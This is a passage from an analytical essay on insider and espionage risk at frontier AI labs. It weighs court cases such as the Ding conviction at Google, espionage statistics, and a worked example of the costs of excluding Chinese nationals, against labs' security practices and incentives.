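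Labs also have to protect themselves from each other because researchers often move between companies and take what they know with them, as Brundage observes. Access limits and file monitoring that hinder a departing employee will also hinder a foreign spy, so guarding against competitors gives labs some protection against China.

Gekker and colleagues point out that a company without a proper vetting system can't bid for classified contracts or receive classified warnings about threats, but they caution that overly strict personnel rules make a lab less attractive to the best researchers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the government could make good security a condition of federal contracts. They acknowledge that labs already have reason to protect their reputations and valuable inventions, but doubt that this is enough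 to secure them against a state. A lab that believes its competitors are neglecting security has a reason to do the same.

Labs can even benefit from talking about Chinese spies, because emphasising the Chinese threat can help their lobbying. Arnold reports that labs and their lobbyists argue for export controls to slow China down and for light regulation at home, on the grounds that American companies must innovate faster than China.

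An executive can warn about the threat from China without saying anything about the lab's own employees. She can tell Congress that Beijing wants to steal American AI and tell her staff that nobody is under suspicion because of where they were born, and both statements may be true. The lab benefits from both messages, so its general warnings about Chinese espionage are poor evidence that it takes insider risk seriously.

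Universities publish most of their research, so they lose less than a lab does when somebody copies it, and many rely on tuition from Chinese students. But they risk losing federal grants if they break research-security rules. Because its L is smaller and its C is large, a university has less reason of its own than a lab does to screen people.

### What the explanation predicts

If dependence on Chinese-born researchers leads institutions to discount espionage, they should behave in particular ways. Each of these also has an innocent explanation.

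| Expected behaviour | Innocent explanation | Evidence against discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions warn less about their staff than about hackers | Hackers may be the greater threat to model weights | An institution warns candidly about insiders although this hurts its recruiting |
| They resist nationality rules but accept other security measures | Nationality may be a poor guide to who will steal | They adopt strict vetting for everyone, at a similar cost in lost hires |
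| They tighten screening only after a scandal or outside pressure | The scandal may have given them new information | They tighten it before any public case or government demand |

The second row needs particular care. A lab that opposes a nationality ban and also resists background checks, access limits and file monitoring looks like it is protecting its recruitment. If it opposes the ban but has already adopted those other measures, it probably just thinks the ban is a bad idea.

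Comparing labs would be more informative than studying any one of them. If dependence matters, labs with many Chinese-born researchers should screen less and object to screening more than labs with few, after allowing for size and wealth. If both groups behave alike, competition or ordinary underinvestment in security is the better explanation. Nobody can make this comparison properly while the labs keep their staff numbers secret.

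The claim that dependence leads institutions to discount espionage must also be testable. Some critics treat a lab's silence as proof of denial, its warnings as public relations and its spending on security as cover. Nothing a lab could do would count against that theory, so we can't learn anything about labs from it.

### Why motive does not settle the argument

In *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, Dana defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a substantial risk to professional judgement. The judgement may still be sound. When a lab argues that a ban would send engineers to China, its wish to keep them has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The lab may also know more than its critics, since it has talked to the people who turned down its offers.

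An executive's self-interest matters much more when outsiders must take her word that her company has found no spies than when she argues that screening drives people away and publishes data on resignations to support the claim. In the second case, others can check her reasoning.

People who recommend more security have interests too. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier labs, and it calls for more of that testing. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this at the start, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that the methods or recommendations favoured the company. A lab that opposes screening on the grounds that it would lose too many good people could likewise let outside reviewers examine its hiring and resignation records.

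## How large is the insider risk, and does nationality predict it?

Nobody knows how often insiders steal from AI labs, so outsiders rely on a few court cases, counts of espionage prosecutions, and what officials and security staff tell journalists. The court cases show that insiders do steal AI technology and that at least one hoped to get rich from it in China. It is harder to establish whether a Chinese national is more likely to steal than a colleague from elsewhere, and by how much.

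Legal terms add to the difficulty. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who takes a company's secrets to benefit anyone but the owner commits theft of trade secrets. The more serious offence, economic espionage, also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The government need not have asked for the secrets, so even a conviction for economic espionage doesn't prove that a foreign state directed the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a Google engineer's argument that he couldn't be guilty of "espionage" because no state had sponsored or coordinated his alleged theft.

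### Linwei Ding and Google

That engineer was Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had moved to California at 23. He joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began taking confidential documents on 21 May 2022. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They described Google's AI chips, the machines that house them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

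Ding was looking for work in China at the time. According to The Wire China, which reconstructed the story from trial evidence, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. A Beijing start-up then offered to make him its chief technology officer. When its chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once he had left the job. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could replicate and improve on Google's system.

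Google's security staff first noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. When an investigator called him, he said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's files. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later somebody tipped off Google about Zhisuan. The company searched his older activity only after that tip, and found the first 1,000 files. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

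Google already logged file transfers, limited access to sensitive documents and had an alarm for employees whose badge and login appeared in different places. Ding still went undetected for about 18 months with the help of an ordinary note-taking app. His citizenship gave Google no new information after it hired him. His second job, five months in China and bulk copying of documents were much more specific warning signs, but nobody connected them in time.

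In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but left the theft counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

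Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but their evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes Chhabria pressing them on this gap at a hearing before the ruling. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that, at most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

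Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

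People continue to cite the original verdict. Banks and Grassley relied on it in April 2026, before the judge overturned half of it. In December, after that ruling, the news agency IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reported the economic-espionage conviction without mentioning the acquittal. Ding's case shows that a Google insider stole AI secrets while planning a career in China, but not that Beijing recruited him.

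This distinction matters for prevention, since a lab trying to catch a similar case would do better to watch for secret outside businesses than for contact with intelligence officers. It may seem less important to a lab worried about losing its lead. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, so China might have gained the technology either way, though prosecutors never showed that Ding sent the files to anyone.

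### A lawsuit and a hidden recorder

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to his own devices, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares around the same time. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges issue such orders to prevent harm while a case continues, so the order did not establish that Li had stolen anything. OpenAI is also American, so if xAI's account is right, the case is evidence of the ordinary risk that staff take secrets to a domestic competitor.

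Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder, is a Saudi national who would have looked like a safe hire in most background checks. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that he had attended MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade before OpenAI gave him a mid-level job in 2025. He was also a part-time partner in a venture fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. A check on outside interests might have found this, though there is nothing sinister about such a job.

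The FBI arrested Alfozan in October 2026. The bureau says that he consulted a chatbot about planting the device, that a camera recorded him trying to retrieve it, and that he and his wife had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Prosecutors later added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

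According to IANS, Alfozan is charged with only one count of intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer says they have acknowledged finding no new evidence that he did so or that he stole trade secrets. A court released him on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors want to revoke the bond and say they are still investigating what he planned to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

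### When courts do find a foreign state

A few cases in other industries come closer to showing a state's role. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at the turbine maker GE Power, hid company files inside other files and emailed them to himself and to a partner in China. He also sought funding from Chinese government bodies for companies he was starting there. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), he was a US citizen born in China. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but not on several other charges, and the Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction.

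The clearest finding that a technology employee worked for a foreign state involves Saudi Arabia. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen and former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and the *Appendix* (2025) to his petition reproduces the lower courts' rulings.

| Engineer or employee | Charge or claim | Result | Link to a foreign state |
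|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Trade-secret theft and economic espionage | Guilty of theft; judge acquitted him of espionage; appeal under way | He courted state-linked customers; no proof of direction |
| Li, xAI | Civil claim that he copied files | Temporary court order in 2025 | His new employer was American |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Intercepting oral communications | Not-guilty plea | Prosecutors allege Saudi contacts but haven't charged him as an agent |
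| Zheng, GE Power | Economic espionage and theft | Guilty of conspiracy to commit economic espionage | He sought Chinese government funding |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Acting as an unregistered agent | Guilty in 2022; later appeals | Jury found that he acted for Saudi Arabia |

Courts will tend to miss it when a state directs a theft, because the officials who gave the orders are abroad and their records are secret. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned a 15-year-old prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of buying stolen DuPont technology. Prosecutors had won a 15-year sentence against Walter Liew, the businessman who sold Pangang the secrets, but they never convicted the company. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, says that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

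### What the wider counts can tell us

Five cases can't yield a rate, so researchers have compiled longer lists. The best known comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000* lists 224 publicly reported incidents up to 2023. CSIS attributed 49% of them to employees of the Chinese military or government, 41% to private Chinese citizens and 10% to people who weren't Chinese, most of them Americans recruited by Chinese officials. Nearly half of the incidents involved hacking, and just over half targeted commercial technology.

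The CSIS list shows that China spies on American companies persistently. But it covers only Chinese espionage, so it can't show whether Chinese employees steal more often than others do. That comparison would require counting the thefts by each group and dividing by the number of people in it. CSIS also left out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property, and it could only include incidents that somebody had detected and made public.

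In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, identified 1,485 people who had committed espionage or related crimes between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, and about 35% were born in China, Mexico, Iran, Taiwan or Russia. He calculated that a foreign-born resident had a one in 2.2 million chance each year of committing such a crime and getting caught, compared with one in 13.1 million for someone born in the United States.

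A sixfold difference is substantial, and it counts against the claim that origin has no predictive value. Cato also had no motive to exaggerate it. But the figure compares everyone born abroad with everyone born in America, so it is weak evidence about engineers. Government was the victim in 83% of the cases and business in only 16%. The low absolute rates are equally weak evidence about engineers, because they cover the whole population, and foreign spies have much more reason to approach someone who can copy a frontier model.

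The figure also depends on whom investigators chose to look for. If they were twice as likely to catch a foreign-born thief as an American-born one, the true ratio would be three instead of six. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but Andrew Kim, a law professor, found signs of it in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018). He randomly sampled Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015 and inferred the ethnicity of the 187 defendants from their names. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 on. Prosecutors failed to prove espionage or any other serious crime against about a fifth of the defendants with Asian names, twice the proportion for those with Western names. Convicted defendants with Chinese names were sentenced to an average of 25 months, compared with 11 for those with Western names.

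Chinese theft may really have grown after 2009, and longer sentences may reflect more serious crimes, but these explanations make it harder to account for the difference in failed cases. If prosecutors had applied the same standard to everyone, they should have lost about equally often across groups, although Kim's sample is small and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. His method also can't distinguish Chinese nationals from Americans of Chinese descent. Even Chhabria, who presided over Ding's conviction, said during the case that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

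Together, these studies make it likely that people with ties to China account for a disproportionate share of technology theft, especially theft meant to benefit China. But they can't support a precise estimate of how much more likely lab employees with such ties are to steal technology.

### Attempts and successes

Intelligence officials and corporate security teams see much more than the courts do. DiMolfetta reported that witnesses at a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 warned that foreign spies were targeting American AI labs. On 2 December, *The New York Times* published an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. According to IANS's summary, the *Times* found that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that they worked for Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate rivals as well as China.

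In the most detailed account, a woman approached a Google engineer at a New York gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he had grown up in California, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. The approach failed. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was probably a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. That is one person's estimate, and publicity can increase the number of suspected cases by making staff more alert.

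Official statistics have the same weakness. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. These figures cover contractors and universities with security clearances, so they may not reflect what happens at frontier labs.

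The number of prosecutions may soon become an even worse guide to the size of the insider risk. A strike force set up by the Justice and Commerce Departments had brought 25 criminal cases over technology theft by the end of 2024, but the Trump administration disbanded it. A drop in cases in 2027 could therefore reflect fewer investigators rather than less theft.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the prosecutions and reporting described here include none since then. Ding took documents about hardware and software, and the allegations against Alfozan concern recordings, photographs and uploaded files. The lack of known thefts is somewhat reassuring, because a stolen frontier model would be hard to use at scale without anyone noticing. But Google took 18 months to notice Ding, so a lab with weaker monitoring could have lost its weights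 without knowing.

### Could Beijing force an engineer to spy?

Critics who want to treat Chinese nationals differently often argue that China can compel a loyal employee to spy, and say they aren't questioning anyone's loyalty. Some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

Discussion of this question usually starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. An engineer in San Francisco with a Chinese passport therefore has a legal duty that her American colleagues don't. However, China can't enforce the duty in California, and a security service could threaten her without a statute. The law is good evidence of what Beijing expects from its citizens, but not of how often officers make such demands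 of people abroad or how often they succeed.

Pressure on relatives is a more practical threat. China has used it in Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring home people it accuses of corruption. At a 2023 trial in Brooklyn, jurors heard that agents had flown a man's elderly father from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to return. Most of the documented targets have been fugitives, dissidents and members of persecuted minorities, so extending the pattern to AI engineers is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because an engineer at a frontier lab may be worth more to Beijing than a former official. A successful threat would also leave little public trace, because the victim has strong reason to keep quiet.

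These two premises apply to different people. The intelligence law applies to Chinese citizens, and China considers people who settle abroad and take another nationality to have lost their Chinese nationality. Pressure on relatives depends on where the relatives live, not on the engineer's citizenship.

The third premise is about money. Prosecutors in the Ding case said the Chinese state uses talent programmes to reward people for transferring knowledge from abroad, with salaries, research funds or laboratory space. Ding applied to one in Shanghai in December 2023 and promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. But he had taken the first files 19 months earlier, so the programme can hardly have tempted him to start. Many people have joined talent programmes openly without stealing anything, and the programmes have also recruited foreigners.

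The evidence is thinnest for the last premise, that enough people give in for the risk to matter. In one of the few well-documented approaches, a Chinese intelligence officer named Xu Yanjun cultivated a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation, starting with an invitation to give a talk in Nanjing. The engineer went without telling his employer. After the FBI confronted him, he helped draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. The case shows that Chinese-born engineers can be both vulnerable to Chinese intelligence and valuable allies against it.

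The senators' letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published, bases its claims about coercion on an April 2025 report it doesn't name. The description fits *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI risks. The Harrises relied heavily on conversations with current and former officials, security specialists and lab employees, many of whom they didn't name. People with access to classified information can often speak only anonymously, and their warnings deserve attention. But outsiders can't tell whether several anonymous accounts describe different incidents or the same one.

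The report's claim about whom the Ministry of State Security targets is plausible and fits Xu's methods, but a lab would also need to know how many of the people approached agree to help. Suppose officers approach 100 Chinese-born engineers a year. If 50 agree, a lab faces an emergency. If only one agrees and 60 report the approach, the lab's Chinese-born staff are among its best sources of warning, and a policy that alienates them could make the lab less safe.

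### An example with invented numbers

Excluding Chinese nationals may not be worthwhile even if they are several times more likely than other staff to steal. In a hypothetical lab of 2,000 staff, 400 are Chinese nationals. The assumed chance of committing a serious theft in a given year is one in 1,000 for each Chinese national and one in 5,000 for each other employee.

Expected thieves among Chinese nationals: 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.40.

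Expected thieves among other staff: 1,600 ÷ 5,000 = 0.32.

The total is 0.72 expected thefts a year, or about seven every ten years. If the lab excludes all 400 Chinese nationals, it removes 0.40 of those expected thefts, or 56%. It also loses a fifth of its staff, and 999 of every 1,000 people it excludes would have stolen nothing that year.

Most labs would fill the empty posts, and 400 replacements at a rate of one in 5,000 would add 0.08 expected thefts. The total would then fall only to 0.40, a 44% reduction. The results depend mainly on the ratio between the two rates.

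| Rate among Chinese nationals | Rate among others | Reduction if posts stay empty | Reduction if others fill them | Innocent people per 1,000 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 0% | 999.8 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 33% | 17% | 999.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 56% | 44% | 999 |
| 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 | 83% | 79% | 996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 56% | 44% | 999.9 |

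In the first row, nationality predicts nothing, and the lab reduces theft only by employing fewer people. In the fourth row, nationality is a strong predictor, yet 996 of every 1,000 people excluded are innocent. The last row has the same ratio as the third but a tenth of the thefts, so the percentages are the same but the benefit is almost nothing.

Critics of the labs can fairly reply that the number of innocent people excluded isn't decisive when the stakes are high enough. With the original rates and replacements, exclusion prevents 0.32 thefts a year. If each theft cost the lab and the country $22 billion, as in the earlier screening example, that would save about $7 billion a year, or $17.6 million for each person excluded. Few employees are worth that much, so on those assumptions a ban looks attractive, however unfair it is to the people excluded.

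But the calculation leaves out what the 400 would do next. If only 1% of them took jobs at Chinese AI companies, four people who know the lab's methods would be working there, while the ban would have prevented a third of a theft on average. A departing engineer may know less than a thief could copy, and may respect her confidentiality agreement. But ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced moved to China within six years without any ban, so 1% is not an unreasonably high guess.

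Chinese intelligence would also adapt to a ban. If it put more effort into recruiting other staff, and their annual rate of theft rose from one in 5,000 to one in 4,000, the lab of 2,000 would expect 0.50 thefts a year. The ban would have reduced the total by 31% instead of 44%.

A narrower rule would disrupt fewer careers. If 100 of the 2,000 staff can access the model weights and 20 of those are Chinese nationals, the lab could move only those 20 to other work, instead of all 400. That would remove the same 56% of the expected thieves from the group with access, before counting any among the replacements. It would not protect training methods, which far more than 100 people are likely to know.

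### Whom a nationality rule misses

The invented rates put everyone who isn't a Chinese national in one low-risk group, but court records show how varied that group is. Zheng was a US citizen when he sent GE's turbine files to China. Liew, who came from Malaysia, was also a US citizen. One of his main sources of DuPont's secrets was Robert Maegerle, an American who had worked at the company for 35 years. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped none of these three men, even though they all served Chinese buyers or business plans.

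It would also have missed people working for other countries. Abouammo was an American who worked for Saudi Arabia. In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. A lab that banned citizens of every country whose citizens have faced such charges would have to exclude Americans and citizens of close American allies.

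Some insiders help without meaning to steal anything. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the favour while he was travelling. Training staff to refuse such requests, or installing doors that require more than a badge, would have worked regardless of either person's nationality.

Spies can also start with executives instead of engineers. According to IANS, US officials believe that a woman who had an affair with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has told House committee leaders that he doesn't believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated. Whether or not it is true, a chief executive knows a company's plans, can overrule its security staff and is unlikely to face the same checks as a new engineer.

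## Have AI labs played down the risk?

In 2024, people with inside knowledge of the frontier labs described careless security and at least one official who dismissed the threat of Chinese theft. Since then the labs have hired former intelligence officers, tightened screening and closed off parts of their offices, so it is hard to argue that they ignore espionage. There is much less evidence that any lab has accepted a security measure that would make it lose many researchers. If dependence on Chinese-born staff biases the labs, they would avoid that kind of measure.

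### Two accounts from June 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs for an investigation they coordinated with the State Department. They told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that others ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. They wouldn't name the labs because they wanted to protect their sources.

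Edouard Harris also said that a security official at one lab had told an AI worker that the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. That reasoning is poor, because a competent thief might hide the resemblance, or steal a training method whose effects would show only in a later model. By the official's own test, the lab should have started to worry in January 2025, when DeepSeek's model startled American companies. If Harris's story is accurate, the official was discounting the risk.

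However, the story reached the newspaper third-hand and concerns an unnamed official at an unnamed lab. Gladstone advises the government on AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. The State Department said the firm's assessment didn't necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. According to The Washington Times, Google DeepMind had told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of how China might use it.

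Letting staff use laptops in cafés is weak evidence that a lab is lax because it depends on Chinese-born researchers. A lab could forbid the practice without losing a single foreign researcher, so one that allows it is probably careless or in a hurry. Edouard Harris said that people in the industry often opposed taking time for security on the grounds that China would catch up. They were citing fear of China, not recruitment, as a reason for less security.

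OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned in an internal memo that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some members of the board. He said that human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

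OpenAI said the concerns Aschenbrenner raised hadn't led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. Aschenbrenner said the company's leaders were unhappy because he had gone to the board, which would annoy executives whatever the memo was about. He also admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

If someone did call his concern racist, then fear of prejudice directly got in the way of a security discussion. But this is one man's account of one conversation, and human resources doesn't decide how a lab protects its weights. Outsiders haven't seen the memo, so they can't tell whether it dealt only with the Chinese government's methods or cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues, which would give an employer good reason to object.

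The best early evidence against the charge came in the same month, when the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants because of fears about Chinese spying. Saxena, who summarised the report for the website Asia Financial, adds that the venture capital firm Sequoia was asking companies it had invested in to do the same. Some companies had turned to outside screening services such as Strider Technologies, which collects data on how foreign agencies approach their targets, including through Chinese talent programmes, and uses AI to flag people for further checks.

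Screening this way will probably flag many Chinese-born employees at a lab that has many of them, so Google and OpenAI apparently accepted some friction with staff they needed. Nobody reported how many people they flagged or turned away. The change came after two years of warnings from Washington and three months after prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer. The timing fits the prediction that labs tighten screening under outside pressure, but also the innocent explanation that they had learned something new.

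### The insiders Anthropic did not promise to stop

Anthropic has acknowledged in writing that its defences did not cover some insiders. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard for protecting the model's weights. The standard excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The company had broadened this exclusion shortly before the release.

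Anthropic probably would not have published this exclusion if it wanted the public to think insider risk was small. But a company can admit a risk and still spend too little on it, and critics complained that Anthropic had changed the standard to one it could meet. The exclusion may have been realistic, since RAND's researchers thought labs would need years to defend themselves against the best-funded states.

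The labs apparently still can't reliably protect their model weights from governments. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at level three can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The *Financial Times* warned about hackers, but a state that can also recruit an employee would find it easier to steal the weights.

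### A researcher who found Anthropic too hostile to China

Some Chinese researchers think at least one lab talks about the Chinese threat too much. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year. In a blog post the following month, he attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's statements about China, especially an announcement that called the country an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. His other reasons depended on internal information he couldn't share.

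Yao's post is good evidence that hostile language can help drive a researcher away, but one resignation can't show how often that happens. He said the language was less than half of his reason for leaving, and he moved to another American lab. He objected to how Anthropic described China in public, and might not have minded a background check.

Anthropic didn't become noticeably gentler about China after he left. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. If fear of losing Chinese-born staff had silenced Anthropic about China in general, it would have avoided that public accusation. The fear could still affect what it says about its own employees, where a careless sentence could offend hundreds of them.

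### "A national strategic asset"

In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security for OpenAI, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". Dwoskin and colleagues presented her remark as an example of Silicon Valley's case for recruiting more people from abroad. A critic might have expected someone in her job to mention the danger, but her remark was about what the United States gains from these workers, not how many of them would steal. In the earlier model's terms, she was arguing that D, the country's loss when talented people go elsewhere, is large. She could believe that and also believe that theft is a serious threat.

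Her proposal for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" would reduce some security risks and increase others. Nobody could threaten Chinese nationals with the loss of their visas once they became Americans, but officials in China could still put pressure on any parents living there. The deemed-export rule would also stop applying to the new citizens. A faster route might reduce the overall risk if it kept thorough background checks, but could increase it if it skipped them.

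Mulligan's position was convenient for OpenAI, which would find it easier to keep foreign employees if they became citizens sooner. OpenAI would have been playing down the risk if it had used the value of foreign staff as a reason not to examine them. But the *Financial Times* had reported two years earlier that the company was examining them more closely, so the remark is better read as describing the benefits of foreign staff, to be weighed against the risk.

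### Investigators and turnstiles

Anthropic and OpenAI each hired more than twice as many people for counterintelligence in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic made 33 hires up to mid-November, OpenAI made 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia made 16. Ma reported these figures in *Fortune*, using data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Most of the jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000.

The labs also appointed well-known intelligence veterans. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who had run the NSA's cybersecurity work. Such people can give good advice, but they also help a company win government contracts and trust in Washington, so their appointments are weak evidence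 about how it monitors its staff.

These hires began well before the scandals of autumn 2026. Anthropic had made 23 by the end of 2025 and OpenAI made nine that year, all before Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested over a hidden recorder in October 2026. Neither company waited for a public case of its own, though both had Google's experience with Ding to learn from.

Even so, the hiring figures don't test whether a lab would put security ahead of recruitment. If all 56 people Anthropic hired over the three years stayed, their salaries would total $11 million to $28 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone as $16.8 billion. Hiring investigators also doesn't require a lab to lose any researchers, so a lab could employ dozens of them and still be reluctant to let them question its best engineers.

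Some of the new security staff may not be looking for foreign spies. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that *The American Prospect* found Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist as part of an effort to track activists who oppose advanced AI. It isn't clear whether Revelio would count such a job as counterintelligence.

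Restricted office access is stronger evidence that labs are thinking about their own employees, because turnstiles inside a building don't stop hackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates its private meeting rooms from those that visitors use. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

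OpenAI also trains employees in counterintelligence, including how to recognise a honey trap, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Like turnstiles, this training applies to staff of every nationality and is unlikely to drive many away. A lab would prefer such measures if it depended on Chinese-born researchers, but also if it had concluded that nationality is a poor way to find spies.

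### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic discussed both its need for foreign staff and the danger of spies when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. An American company must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, that lists the risks to investors. Shareholders can sue over important omissions, so companies tend to list everything. Anthropic's filing had 90 pages of risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate.

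Anthropic wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Unlike a boilerplate warning about insiders, this describes actual events, and the company could face legal trouble if it were untrue. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they had joined.

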